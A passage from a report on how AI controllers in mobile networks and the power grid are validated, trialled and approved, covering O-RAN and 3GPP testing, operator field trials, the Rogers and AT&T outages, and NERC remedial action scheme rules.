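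In a simulated city street, a roadside transmitter sends data to moving vehicles. The transmitter and each receiver have 16 antenna elements, which gives 256 theoretical pairs of transmitting and receiving beams, of which 61 appear as best choices in the data. The network receives a simple picture of the road, with one value for the receiving vehicle, another for other vehicles and zero elsewhere, and must select the pair that gives the strongest signal.

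Alavirad and colleagues first examined the answers in the dataset and found that one beam pair accounted for more than half of them. A program that always chose this pair would be right more than half the time without learning anything, so an accuracy of 55% could be almost worthless, even with 61 options to choose from. The training and test sets contained the pairs in similar proportions, which is normally a sign of a good random split. Here it meant that the test set had the same imbalance, so testing on it could not reveal the problem.

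A map of the receivers' positions showed that most lay along one diagonal, although the model was supposed to work across the whole area. The test data came from the same diagonal, so a good test score would not have shown whether the model worked in the other two corners. In safety-case terms, the developers had evidence for a much smaller operating domain than the one they intended.

The model also overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training examples instead of learning a pattern that applies to new ones. Its accuracy on the training data rose over successive rounds of training, while its accuracy on the validation data, which it had not learned from, stayed flat. Alavirad and colleagues suggest that a simpler model or a penalty on large weights might help.

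They then made small changes to the inputs, chosen to provoke mistakes, and accuracy dropped considerably. The model confused beam pair 11 with pair 19 almost 400 times, and pair 19 with pair 20 about 375 times. How much this matters depends on who can alter the inputs. The simulation assumes that every vehicle's position arrives through an error-free channel, but a real vehicle could report a false position. Counting errors this way also gives every wrong answer equal weight, although the second-best beam may be nearly as strong as the best.

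Alavirad and colleagues explained individual decisions using SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input pushed the model towards or away from an answer. In the case they examined, the influential pixels mostly lay along the same diagonal as the receivers. This was consistent with the earlier finding about the data but revealed no new fault.

The last test imitated drift. Alavirad and colleagues flipped the pictures horizontally, which moved the vehicles to the opposite diagonal. Nobody had worked out the best beams for these mirrored scenes, so it was impossible to calculate accuracy. They measured the model's uncertainty instead, using entropy:

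$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{61} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to beam pair $i$. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its confidence in one pair, and about 4.1 when it considers all 61 equally likely. The distribution of entropy changed after the flip, which suggested that the model had not learned to handle vehicles in those positions.

A model's entropy is a useful warning signal because an operator can calculate it without knowing the right answers. But it measures confidence rather than correctness. A model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and its entropy may then hardly change.

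The model did badly, but the example sets no limits on acceptable imbalance or loss of accuracy. A laboratory would also struggle to repeat all the tests on a commercial xApp, because the most informative findings came from the training data and training record, which a supplier may regard as trade secrets. With access only to inputs and outputs, the laboratory could still try altered inputs and, if the app reveals its probabilities, measure entropy, but it would find it much harder to discover why the model failed.

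### Train offline first

The O-RAN specifications require developers to train and validate a model offline before it enters the network. *Intelligence and Learning in O-RAN for Data-driven NextG Cellular Networks* (2020) explains that learning methods usually start from random settings, so a model that began learning on a live network could cause inefficiency or even outages.

Once the model passes validation, developers publish it in a catalogue from which the operator can deploy it. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) adds that the operator should monitor models in service and retrain those that perform poorly. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) recommends a simulated O-RAN environment for early tests, followed by integration into the full system to check that all components communicate properly.

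The rule keeps untrained models off the network, but without minimum performance requirements it can't ensure that a trained one performs well. Validation showed that the beam-selection model was overfitted, but somebody would still have had to decide whether the result was bad enough to keep the model out of the catalogue.

Sources differ on how fixed a model must be after validation. *An Overview and Solution for Democratizing AI Workflows at the Network Edge* (2024) reports that the Alliance accepts online training on the near-real-time RIC, but only to fine-tune a model already trained offline. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) assumes that nobody may modify an xApp after its training and verification. Fine-tuning would gradually make the model's validation results less relevant.

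Meanwhile, the specifications are making retraining easier. In July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE listed improvements to the R1 data models for training and deploying AI models, and a new use case for storing them. A standard way to request training lets an rApp from one supplier use another supplier's platform, but judging the new model still requires a separate standard.

### Apps that work alone but conflict together

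Even a thorough test of one app leaves out the other apps. Cinemre and colleagues describe three kinds of conflict that the O-RAN specifications recognise:

- **Direct conflict.** Two apps want different values for the same setting. One raises a transmitter's power to help users at the edge of a cell, while another lowers it to reduce interference.
- **Indirect conflict.** Two apps change different settings that affect the same result. One changes the signal threshold at which phones move to a neighbouring cell, and another tilts the antenna. Both move the effective boundary of the cell.
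- **Implicit conflict.** Two apps pursue different goals and interfere with each other in a way that is hard to see. One switches off radio units to save energy while another needs them to keep a promise of high data rates.

A controller can detect a direct conflict by comparing requests. Implicit conflicts are harder to detect because every request may look reasonable, and the harm appears only in later measurements. They also depend on circumstances, so the energy-saving app and the data-rate app may run all night without conflict and begin to conflict in the morning rush.

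Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. With $n$ apps there are $2^n - n - 1$ possible groups of two or more. Ten apps form 45 pairs but 1,013 such groups, and a tester would need to examine each group under different traffic conditions. Updating one app would put an untested version in more than half of those groups.

Engineers have tried several ways to handle conflicts between apps. One gives some apps priority and rejects conflicting requests from the others, which is simple but may discard the better decision. Another trains the apps together so that they learn to cooperate, but competing suppliers may be unable or unwilling to do this. PACIFISTA, a system that Cinemre and colleagues review, builds a statistical profile of each app under different conditions, estimates how severely it would conflict with others, and can block or remove it if the estimate exceeds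 a threshold. PACIFISTA is the most useful of these methods for approval because it produces evidence about combinations of apps before deployment, but somebody has to profile the apps in detail for many situations.

Cinemre and colleagues propose a scheduler that decides which apps should be active at a given moment. They simulated two separately trained xApps, one that controls transmission power and another that allocates blocks of radio spectrum to users. The scheduler achieved a higher total transmission rate than the independently deployed apps, and did best when they added simple baseline apps to its choices. No app has to be retrained, which suits a network with several suppliers.

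However, the scheduler is itself a learned controller, so it needs its own validation, and its operator may have to update it for new apps or goals. Total transmission rate is also a narrow measure of success, since a scheduler could raise it by favouring users who already have a strong signal.

The Alliance is still working on the problem. Its near-real-time RIC group has published a specification on detecting, resolving and avoiding conflicts between xApps. In July 2026 the Alliance added its first technical report on conflicts between services on R1 and a second version of its study on conflicting A1 policies. Both July documents contain analysis and recommendations, but neither certifies that a particular set of apps is compatible.

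### Checking decisions at run time

An operator could also monitor an app's decisions while it runs. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a reinforcement learning xApp that divides radio capacity among three network slices. A slice is a share of the network reserved for one type of service, here fast broadband, large numbers of simple devices, or messages that must arrive quickly. Every 250 milliseconds, the xApp sets each slice's capacity and chooses how to share it among users.

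Formal verification, which tries to prove that a model's outputs meet a requirement for all inputs in a given range, is usually too slow for this. Soundrarajan and colleagues instead trained decision trees, which classify data through a series of simple questions, to predict a user's slice from the user's data rate, packets and waiting data. The operator already knows the correct slice and uses the predictions to check whether the xApp still treats each slice in the distinctive way it learned during training. A wrong prediction may indicate drift or an unsuitable decision.

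The trees identified the correct slice 82% of the time for a version of the xApp that maximised data rates, and 91% of the time for one that minimised waiting data. The lower figure relies on 10,000 samples that Soundrarajan and colleagues created with a generative model because the original dataset was too small. Even if the 82% figure is reliable, it is too low for an automatic alarm. An operator who checked one user at every decision and treated each wrong guess as an alarm would get a false alarm about every 1.4 seconds. A practical system would have to look for a sustained rise in wrong guesses.

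The method also measures consistency rather than quality. If an xApp learned to neglect a slice during training and continues to neglect it in service, the trees may not flag it. Soundrarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee and that checking models one at a time is insufficient when many components interact. Run-time checks therefore don't remove the problem of conflicting apps. Their verifier is also not a run-time guard in the strict sense, because it is a learned model and reports problems without blocking decisions.

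### 3GPP's models in the radio link

3GPP has a somewhat easier task than the O-RAN ALLIANCE, since the first AI features in its radio standard mostly make predictions that a device can compare with measurements. There are three main uses. Beam prediction estimates which of a base station's beams will be strongest, so that the phone doesn't have to measure them all. Positioning estimates where the phone is. In the third use, a model predicts channel state information (CSI) or compresses it before the phone sends it. CSI is the phone's description of how the radio path is distorting signals, and the base station uses it to adjust its transmissions.

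Most of these models are one-sided, meaning that the phone or the network can run the whole model by itself. CSI compression uses a two-sided model, in which an encoder in the phone reduces the CSI to a short code and a decoder in the base station reconstructs the CSI from that code. The encoder and decoder have to work together even if competing companies trained them.

3GPP publishes its standards in numbered releases, and the AI work has moved through three of them:

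| Release | AI in the radio link |
|---|---|
| 18 | Study of beam management, positioning and CSI feedback |
| 19 | Binding specifications for one-sided beam prediction, CSI prediction and positioning |
| 20 | Specifications for two-sided CSI compression |

*AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) confirms that the one-sided features reached the binding stage in Release 19. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) reports that 3GPP completed the core specifications in 2025, while work on performance and on conformance tests for phones continues through 2026. Manufacturers have therefore had, for a time, a standard for the features without a complete set of tests. 3GPP does not regard a radio feature as complete until it has both requirements and test cases, according to Nokia's article *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems*, written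 before Release 19 was finished.

### From activation to fallback

"Lifecycle management" is 3GPP's term for handling a model in service. For beam prediction, the network might activate the feature, and the phone would then predict the best beams. The phone or the network would monitor the predictions. If they became unreliable, the network could switch to another model or fall back to conventional beam measurement. Fallback is possible because the AI features in this generation supplement methods that already work without AI.

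Conformance tests can examine much of this without looking inside the model. 3GPP's tests check that equipment follows prescribed procedures and meets minimum performance requirements under repeatable conditions. For AI features, Nokia expected limits on how long a phone takes to activate or switch a model and to report a prediction. It also wanted requirements for how quickly the system detects and corrects a fault, and for how accurate the monitoring is.

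One way to monitor the model is for the phone to report a confidence level with each prediction. This adds little overhead but shares the weakness of the entropy test, since an unreliable model may still output high confidence. The other way is to measure the real beams from time to time and compare them with the predictions. This gives better evidence but uses some of the radio capacity and battery power that prediction was meant to save. A phone that checks one prediction in 50 will need about 50 times as long to gather the same evidence of a decline as a phone that checks them all.

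Generalisation is harder to test. A phone may meet the minimum in the laboratory but do worse with a base station whose antennas have a different layout. Nokia recommends changing the antenna configuration and radio conditions during the test, and specifying how much performance is allowed to fall in conditions unlike those of training. The laboratory equipment also has to improve, because testing a beam-prediction model may need up to 64 beams, whereas a conventional test needs only a few.

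The two-sided models add another difficulty because a laboratory can't test a phone's encoder without a decoder. Alavirad and colleagues explain that the phone maker could supply one, but a pass with that decoder would not show that the phone works with the unknown decoders in other companies' base stations. A standard decoder would give every phone the same test, but Nokia warns that a good encoder might fail with a decoder that doesn't suit it, and that results from a very simple test decoder might not reflect performance in real networks. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) reports that Release 20 includes requirements for the encoder and a specified test decoder. This makes the test repeatable, but how well a pass predicts performance in real networks will depend on how closely the test decoder matches those in real base stations.

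A separate 3GPP specification, TS 28.105, covers managing models elsewhere in the network. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) describes how the specification's interfaces give the operator measures of accuracy and drift, which can help in deciding whether to put a model into service. These functions work more slowly than radio-link monitoring, and they do not set acceptable levels for the measures.

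### When the model changes after the test

A phone passes its conformance tests with a particular model, which the manufacturer may want to replace a year later. Nokia expects such updates to be much more common than updates to conventional algorithms, because radio environments change and better models appear. After an update, the phone's original test results would apply to a model it no longer uses.

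Nokia considers two solutions. Manufacturers could test each updated model thoroughly before sending it to phones, but Nokia calls this almost impossible. Alternatively, each phone could validate models itself and activate only those that pass, which would be more practical for millions of devices in different places. But a phone can test a model only in the conditions it encounters, so a model that passes in a quiet suburb may not have been tested in a crowded railway station. Fallback would limit the damage if monitoring detects the problem.

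The Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT), a group of governments that includes Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, published principles for certifying Open RAN equipment in January 2025. They address updates in general terms. GCOT (2025) proposes a voluntary framework led by industry rather than government, though governments may fund laboratories or require certified products in their own purchases. The principles call for conformance, interoperability and performance tests, with security tests that follow local rules. They also recommend detailed reports on a product's strengths instead of a bare pass or fail.

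GCOT bases performance tests on requirements that customers define, as happened with AirHop's rApp, where an operator's requirements made a functional test possible. GCOT also suggests different levels of certification for private, business and national networks, so a mine's small network would not need the same tests as a national operator's. If the industry agreed on numbers for each level, they could serve as the minimum requirements for an energy-saving app, which the O-RAN use cases lack.

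The GCOT principles state that software, hardware and firmware updates may require recertification, especially if they are major. Industry is to decide which tests to repeat, taking account of risk, past data and how the product is used. The principles don't mention AI, and their distinction between major and minor updates is difficult to apply to retraining. A developer can retrain an xApp without changing its code or interfaces, and the new version would pass the same conformance tests as the old one even if it made very different decisions.

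## Mobile operators: live trials and change control

O-RAN and 3GPP tests mostly check interfaces and procedures, so an operator must test on its own network whether a learned controller makes good decisions. A cautious operator trains the controller in a simulator, runs it in shadow mode, then lets it act on a few cells and compares them with cells the controller does not change. If the results are good, the operator extends the controller to more of the network. At every stage, it keeps a way to quickly restore the old settings.

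Published research mainly covers the early stages. *From Data to Deployment* (Kabeer, Nordin and Lau, 2026) reviews 72 journal studies of data-driven optimisation in mobile networks. Of these, 45 analysed data offline, 18 used replay, emulation or simulation, and nine involved a physical experiment. Only four clearly measured a network indicator after carrying out an action. None reached what Kabeer and colleagues call sustained live control, which requires repeated automatic decisions on a production network, monitoring of the effect on service, and documented recovery or rollback. The review covers only journal articles, so it excludes companies' own accounts of their trials.

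### An antenna-tilt agent in Malaga

Ericsson's *AI*, one of the more detailed company accounts, describes two older trials of reinforcement learning. The Spanish operator MásMóvil wanted less congestion and faster downloads in Malaga at busy hours, and could tilt many of its antennas there remotely. Tilting an antenna down concentrates its signal near the mast, while tilting it up extends the signal but may interfere with neighbouring cells.

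The agent first learned in a simulator, which kept its erratic early exploration off the live network. It then received measurements from the live network, changed the tilts in small steps and continued to learn online from the results. The energy-saving app in *Design and Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving* (2024) instead followed the O-RAN advice to train offline and learned only from historical data.

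The trial covered 267 4G cells, and the agent controlled 127 of them. It made eight rounds of changes in five weeks, and no expert reviewed or filtered its decisions. Busy-hour download speeds rose by 12% and congestion fell almost to zero, while traffic volume stayed about the same. The agent's reward for each cell also counted the effect on the nearest neighbouring cells. Without that, it could have improved one cell by pushing users or interference onto the next.

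Switzerland limits the power that mobile networks may radiate, and in the second trial Swisscom wanted to free some of its allowance for a new frequency layer. This time the agent worked out power settings for 100 of 163 cells in Ticino entirely inside an emulator, a partial replica of the live network. The companies then applied the final values directly and adjusted the tilts afterwards. Transmission power fell by 10% while download throughput rose by 12%. A second round brought the total power reduction to 20%, with a smaller throughput gain of 5.5%.

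The Swiss power settings are easier to approve than the Malaga agent because an engineer can read the 100 fixed numbers before they take effect, though the engineer must still trust the emulator. The Malaga agent could correct for the simulator's errors, but nobody who approved it at the start could know how it would behave in week five.

### Trying a controller on recorded data

Ericsson doesn't describe a shadow-mode stage in either trial. A team at its research arm has done something similar with a newer controller, which switches off spare frequency bands to save energy. When a band sleeps, its users move to the remaining bands and may congest them. In *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*, Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how the network would respond to each choice. Every hour, the controller looks for the plan with the most sleep that satisfies

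$$P(\text{average throughput} < 50\ \text{Mbit/s while a band sleeps}) < \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated risk and the throughput is that of the cell still covering the area. Several separately trained networks make the predictions. If they disagree, some of the predicted outcomes are likely to break the limit, and the controller tends to avoid that plan.

In a simulated network with seven sites and 2,000 users, the controller outperformed both a hand-written baseline and reinforcement learning agents trained in the same simulator. Bouton and colleagues then gave the controller data recorded on a live 5G network and examined the actions it proposed, but did not apply them.

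Recorded data show only what happened under the operator's own settings, so the model had to predict what would have happened with a band switched off. Bouton and colleagues warn that such predictions can be poor, and they describe their estimate of the energy savings as coarse. Operators rarely try unusual settings on live networks because doing so may be unsafe, so a model trained on the resulting data may learn to ignore the effects of its own actions. Shadow mode on live data can expose absurd proposals, but like recorded data, it cannot show how users would have responded to a decision that never took effect.

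The design also includes something like a runtime guard. Conventional software in the base station can wake a sleeping band within seconds if the remaining one fills up, whatever the model predicted. However, the learned controller sets the threshold for waking the band, and it keeps the band asleep by setting that threshold close to the maximum. The guard therefore acts only when the other band is nearly full. The simulator left out these rapid wake-ups, so the experiments did not test the guard.

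### Comparing with untouched cells

Download speeds change from week to week for reasons unrelated to a trial, such as holidays or new phones. An operator can allow for this by subtracting the change in cells that the controller left alone:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}),$$

where $T$ is the average speed in the treated cells and $U$ the average in the untouched ones. If the treated cells go from 20 to 22.4 Mbit/s, they have gained 12%. But if the untouched cells go from 20 to 21 Mbit/s over the same weeks, the controller's effect is only 1.4 Mbit/s, or 7%.

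In Malaga, Ericsson monitored the other 140 cells as a benchmark but does not report how their speeds changed, so some of the 12% gain might have occurred anyway. Some of these cells were also neighbours of the treated ones. If a new tilt pushed traffic onto them and slowed them down, comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit. A second comparison group farther away would reduce this problem.

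### Larger trials in 2026

Recent trials are larger, but companies have published less about how they designed them. In the first quarter of 2026, KDDI, a Japanese operator, tested an rApp that reduces interference in the uplink, the signal from phone to base station. Ericsson (2026) reports that uplink traffic was 10% higher during the trial. This makes the gains more impressive, because a busier network is usually slower. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison group or a rollback mechanism.

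KDDI also tried a Samsung optimiser that adjusts each cell's radio settings through the day. In *Samsung's AI RAN optimizer boosts KDDI 5G speeds up to 52%*, De Looper (2026) notes that the companies published only download speeds, not data on dropped calls, failed handovers or delay, and did not explain how the system copes with drift. SoftBank (2026) announced in August that it had tested Ericsson's learned scheduler, which chooses how fast to send data to each phone under current radio conditions.

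| Trial | Scale | Average throughput gain | Highest reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MásMóvil and Ericsson, antenna tilt | 127 4G cells | 12% in busy hours | Not given |
| KDDI and Ericsson, uplink interference | About 1,500 5G and 1,300 4G cells | 3.1% on 5G, 9.6% on 4G | Not given |
| KDDI and Samsung, cell settings | Hundreds of 5G cells | 31% in peak hours | 52% in dense urban areas |
| SoftBank and Ericsson, scheduler | Several locations | About 10% | About 50% |

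SoftBank's highest figure is five times its average, so a maximum alone may be a poor guide to typical results. Ericsson (2026) reports gains of "up to 15 percent" for the same type of scheduler at T-Mobile in the United States, and the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* reports up to 8.9% for an antenna-shaping app at Verizon.

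T-Mobile is trialling Ericsson's scheduler in stages. According to Converge Digest's *T-Mobile and Ericsson Trial AI-Native RAN Scheduler on Live 5G Advanced Network*, the companies first tested it in limited areas, found matching results on a large scale, and are now extending the trial. SoftBank took a similar approach with another Ericsson system, which reshapes antenna coverage as crowds move. SoftBank (2026) reported in January that the system had improved download throughput by about 24% at Expo 2025 in Osaka and that it had since deployed the system at several large venues.

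The suppliers took part in evaluating their own products. For the scheduler trial, SoftBank set the requirements for the test areas, Ericsson trained and tuned the model, and the two companies evaluated it together. This arrangement is reasonable for a commercial decision, since SoftBank bears the consequences, but the evaluation had no independent assessor, which European rail law requires for significant changes.

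### What a successful trial leaves open

These trials give fairly good evidence about average service in the conditions tested, but much weaker evidence about individual cells. If nine cells in ten gained 40% in speed and the tenth lost half its speed, the average gain would still be 31%, the same as in the Samsung trial. De Looper points out that an optimiser rewarded for total throughput could learn to favour busy urban cells over quiet rural ones.

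Rare failures are even harder to assess. Even if none of the eight rounds in Malaga caused a serious fault, eight rounds are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a controller that causes a serious fault in 30% of rounds. Adding cells would help less than adding rounds, because all the cells depend on the same training, so a flaw might affect many of them at once.

A five-week trial will probably not include an earthquake or a stadium evacuation. Emergency calls make up so little of ordinary traffic that average throughput could rise even while some of them failed. Another gap is how controllers affect each other. KDDI tested a second company's rApp in the same field trial as Ericsson's, which showed that both could run on one platform, but Ericsson published no measurements of their interaction.

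### Rogers, July 2022

After a controller enters service, the operator's main protection against a bad update is change control, the reviews, tests and approvals a change must pass before it reaches the live network. Two large outages show how change control can fail. In both, people made ordinary configuration changes, and no learned controller was involved.

Rogers, a Canadian operator, was upgrading its core network, which carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic, in seven phases. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during the sixth phase, staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core. Without the filter, a huge volume of routing information reached the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes.

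The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), commissioned an independent inquiry. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that more than 12 million customers lost service in an outage of about 26 hours. A large proportion could not reach 911, though the public version withholds the numbers. Many phones did not switch to another company's network for emergency calls because Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, even though the network behind them had failed.

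The inquiry confirms that earlier successes had lowered the risk rating of the step that caused the outage. Rogers rated the first change in the series "High" and later ones "Medium". Its rating algorithm gave weight to previous success, so the rating had fallen to "Low" by the sixth phase. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from more senior people or examine it more closely. Xona Partners concluded that the low rating went against industry practice, which treats such a routing change as high risk and requires a laboratory test.

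The core routers also had no limit on how much routing information they would accept. Such a limit would have prevented the collapse. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback, which restores the previous configuration if an engineer loses contact with a router before confirming a change. Xona Partners was unsure whether rollback would have helped with the routers where staff had deleted the filter.

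Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window and did not know which one to reverse. Its engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that depended on the failed core, and talked to each other on Rogers phones. The company had to send people with competitors' SIM cards to remote sites.

Rogers later added overload limits to its routers, built a separate management network, replaced the rating algorithm and expanded its laboratory tests. Regulators followed up mainly by letter. The CRTC's *Staff Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, a Rogers executive, required a response to the inquiry by 10 January 2024. In July, the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) stated that the company's measures had addressed the cause and that Rogers had confirmed implementing all of them.

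### AT&T, February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added misconfigured equipment to the live network during routine maintenance. Three minutes later, the network entered a protective mode that disconnected every device to stop the error from spreading to other systems.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, investigated the outage and counted more than 125 million affected registered devices, 92 million blocked voice calls and 25,000 failed calls to 911 in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). The outage also cut off FirstNet, the network for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. The Commerce Department's inspector general judged in *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's NPSBN Outage Raised a Significant Risk* (2024) that the outage had endangered first responders' readiness across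 the country.

AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did. A second employee was still able to load the change because no control checked whether anyone had approved it. Laboratory tests had not revealed the error, and any tests after installation were also inadequate.

AT&T reversed the change in about two hours, but restoring full service took at least 12 hours because millions of phones tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the system that admits them. Rogers handled this part better in 2022 by readmitting phones gradually, as it had learned to do from an outage in April 2021.

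Within 48 hours AT&T had searched its network for other equipment without these safeguards and installed them. It also changed its procedures so that maintenance can't begin until someone confirms that the required reviews are done. The FCC bureau that investigated referred the case to its enforcement colleagues for possible violations of the rules on outages and 911 calls. It also issued a reminder to the rest of the industry, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), which recommends laboratory validation, checks before and after each change, and a written plan for reversing it. Most of this advice was nearly a decade old, and the notice did not make it compulsory.

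### What this means for frequent model updates

An operator that retrains a controller every week will be tempted to relax its reviews, as Rogers did, because a full review of each new version looks wasteful after months of updates without trouble. A system that lowers a change's risk rating when earlier changes have succeeded will gradually remove those reviews.

Operators have some reason to rely on past success. They make far too many changes to examine all of them in depth, and success is informative when the next change closely resembles the last. But a short record supports very little confidence. Even if Rogers' phases had been identical and independent, five successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 45% for the next one. A full year of weekly updates without a failure would lower that limit only to about 5.6% per update. Rogers' phases were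 also not identical, since the sixth removed a protection the core depended on.

Each retrained version of a model can behave differently, so a clean record for earlier versions is weak evidence about the next. This holds even though retraining may look more like true repetition, because the same software fits the same kind of model to slightly newer data.

A risk rating also depends on how much damage a failure could do. Past success may show that a failure is less likely, but it doesn't reduce that damage. Deleting the filter could have brought down Rogers' core network in any phase. An operator could therefore base the minimum level of testing on how much of the network a change can affect, and never lower it because earlier changes went well. A new model would then need less testing if it were sent to ten antennas than if it were sent to ten thousand cells overnight.

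The kind of review AT&T lacked has no exact equivalent for a learned controller. A colleague can compare a configuration file with the approved design, but can't judge a model by reading its weights. The reviewer would have to check the training data and the test results, and confirm that the version about to go live is the one that passed. Software can enforce this last check by blocking any other version from loading.

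A router automatically rolls back a change if an engineer fails to confirm it, usually within minutes. A bad antenna policy may degrade service slowly while every connection stays up, so a measured decline in service, such as more dropped calls than in the untouched cells, would have to trigger the rollback. The operator should also restore the old settings one group of cells at a time. Switching thousands of cells back at once could send many phones searching for a new cell simultaneously, and AT&T's registration system shows how long a network can take to recover from such a rush.

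## North American grid rules: automatic schemes, configuration baselines and AI tools

Mobile operators largely design their own change controls, but the companies that run North America's bulk power system (the high-voltage network and the larger plants connected to it) must follow those in standards that NERC writes and FERC approves. None of NERC's standards certifies an AI model. They apply to a learned controller only if it does a job, or runs on equipment, that a standard already covers.

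### How a standard binds a utility

Section 215 of the US Federal Power Act gives FERC the power to make NERC's standards binding. In March 2026, for example, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens cyber security for grid systems in the lowest risk category. The standard is part of the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) series, which covers the computers that monitor and control the grid.

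Each requirement comes with a "measure" that lists acceptable evidence, usually dated reports, checklists, test records and correspondence. The utility keeps this evidence for its next audit. NERC and its regional bodies carry out most audits, but FERC staff also lead some each year, as described in *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). The auditors check whether the utility followed the required process and can prove it. They don't test whether a control algorithm makes good decisions.

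For most control software, this check comes after installation. The main exception is the remedial action scheme, which another organisation must approve before it enters service.

### Approval before service

A remedial action scheme detects predetermined conditions on the grid and responds automatically, for instance by disconnecting a generator or some customers, or by rerouting power. Suppose two lines carry a power plant's output to a city, and neither can carry all of it alone. If one line fails, the scheme immediately cuts the plant's output so that the other does not overload.

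NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a copy of the current standard, PRC-012-2, sets out the approval process. The scheme's owner sends a description to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review it, unless the two agree on another schedule. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer because it can see how neighbouring schemes interact and is less likely than the owner's business partners to have a stake in the outcome.

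The owner's description must cover the faults the scheme is meant to handle, the actions it can take, the studies behind the design, and the detection logic and settings. The coordinator checks, among other things, that the logic "appropriately correlates desired actions (outputs) with events and conditions (inputs)". An engineer can compare the short list of rules in a hand-written scheme with the studies, but a neural network has no such list, so the coordinator would need test results. PRC-012-2 lets the coordinator request more information on any aspect of the scheme but does not specify how many test cases would be enough.

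The standard is more helpful on the consequences of failure. If one component malfunctions and the scheme acts when it should not, the grid must still remain stable, avoid cascading failures, and keep its equipment and voltages within limits. NERC notes that the worst case often occurs when the scheme takes all its programmed actions at once. If engineers have shown that the grid can survive this, and that no smaller combination of actions is worse, the result holds however the scheme reaches its decisions. It would still hold after retraining, as long as the new model could take only the same actions and the grid had not changed much.

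The rules offer no equally general protection against a scheme that fails to act. PRC-012-2 requires the grid to meet its performance requirements even if one component of the scheme fails when the scheme is needed. Owners often achieve this with duplicate equipment, but two copies of the same model would probably miss the same unusual fault. A second scheme with conventional logic would be a better backup. A bad prediction from working hardware may not count as a component failure, but the coordinator decides which parts count as components and could include the model.

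These rules are less demanding for "limited impact" schemes, which cannot cause or contribute to failures such as a cascade or a voltage collapse, whether they act wrongly or fail to act. These schemes still need approval before entering service, but they are exempt from the single-component tests. A utility that wanted to try a learned scheme would have good reason to start with a limited impact one.

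Many learned grid controllers would fall outside PRC-012-2. NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes ordinary generator controls, equipment that regulates voltage using measurements from its own substation, and controllers that remotely switch capacitors to regulate voltage where people would otherwise switch them by hand. Federal reliability law also excludes local distribution networks, the setting for much of the research on learned voltage control. A controller excluded on any of these grounds could therefore enter service without the coordinator's approval.

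### Does retraining count as a modification?

An existing scheme needs a new review only after a "functional modification". NERC defines this as a change to the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it takes, its level of redundancy, its hardware (beyond like-for-like replacement) or its logic (beyond correcting existing errors). Changing only a threshold does not count. For example, if a scheme prepares to act when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW, its owner can lower that threshold to 450 MW without a review.

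This settles some cases:

| Change | Closest rule in PRC-012-2 | New review? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a fixed rule with a learned model | New logic | Yes |
| Retraining with readings from a third line | New monitored conditions | Yes |
| Retraining so that the model can trip another generator | New actions | Yes |
| Changing only the threshold applied to the model's output | Trigger level | No |
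| Retraining on recent data, with the same inputs and actions | Logic or trigger level | Unclear |
| Retraining to remove a known mistake | Correction of an existing error | Arguably not |

Retraining on recent data is likely to be the most common of these. An owner could argue that the program is the same and only its numerical settings have changed, as in the 450 MW example. But changing weights can affect a scheme's behaviour very differently from changing a threshold. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the flows on the two lines, in megawatts. The original scheme prepares to act when

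$$x_1 + x_2 > 500.$$

Lowering the threshold to 450 makes the scheme more cautious, and every situation that triggered it before still does. Now suppose the scheme learns a weight for each line, and retraining changes the weights from 1 and 1 to 1.2 and 0.8:

$$1.2\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 > 500.$$

With flows of 200 and 310 MW, the old scheme would have prepared to act because the total was 510, but the new one calculates 488 and does nothing. With flows of 300 and 190 MW, the old scheme would have done nothing because the total was 490, but the new one calculates 512 and prepares to act. Changing two numbers has added some responses and removed others. A neural network has far more weights, so even an engineer who knows exactly which weights changed can't easily tell which responses changed.

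It therefore makes more sense to treat retraining as a change of logic, because the weights determine which actions follow from which conditions, and that is what "logic" means in the coordinator's checklist. The exception for correcting errors should also be narrow for learned schemes, since training a model to fix one mistake can introduce others. However, PRC-012-2 contains no example of a trained model, so an owner could reasonably disagree.

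Reviewing a retrained scheme would be awkward even if everyone agreed that it was necessary. For a functional modification, the coordinator has to review only the proposed changes, with a summary of how the scheme already works, but retraining may affect every decision the scheme makes. If the coordinator took its full four months for each version and reviewed them one at a time, it could approve only three a year. The owner could negotiate a faster schedule, perhaps by agreeing in advance on a fixed set of simulated faults for every new version.

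### Checks every five or six years

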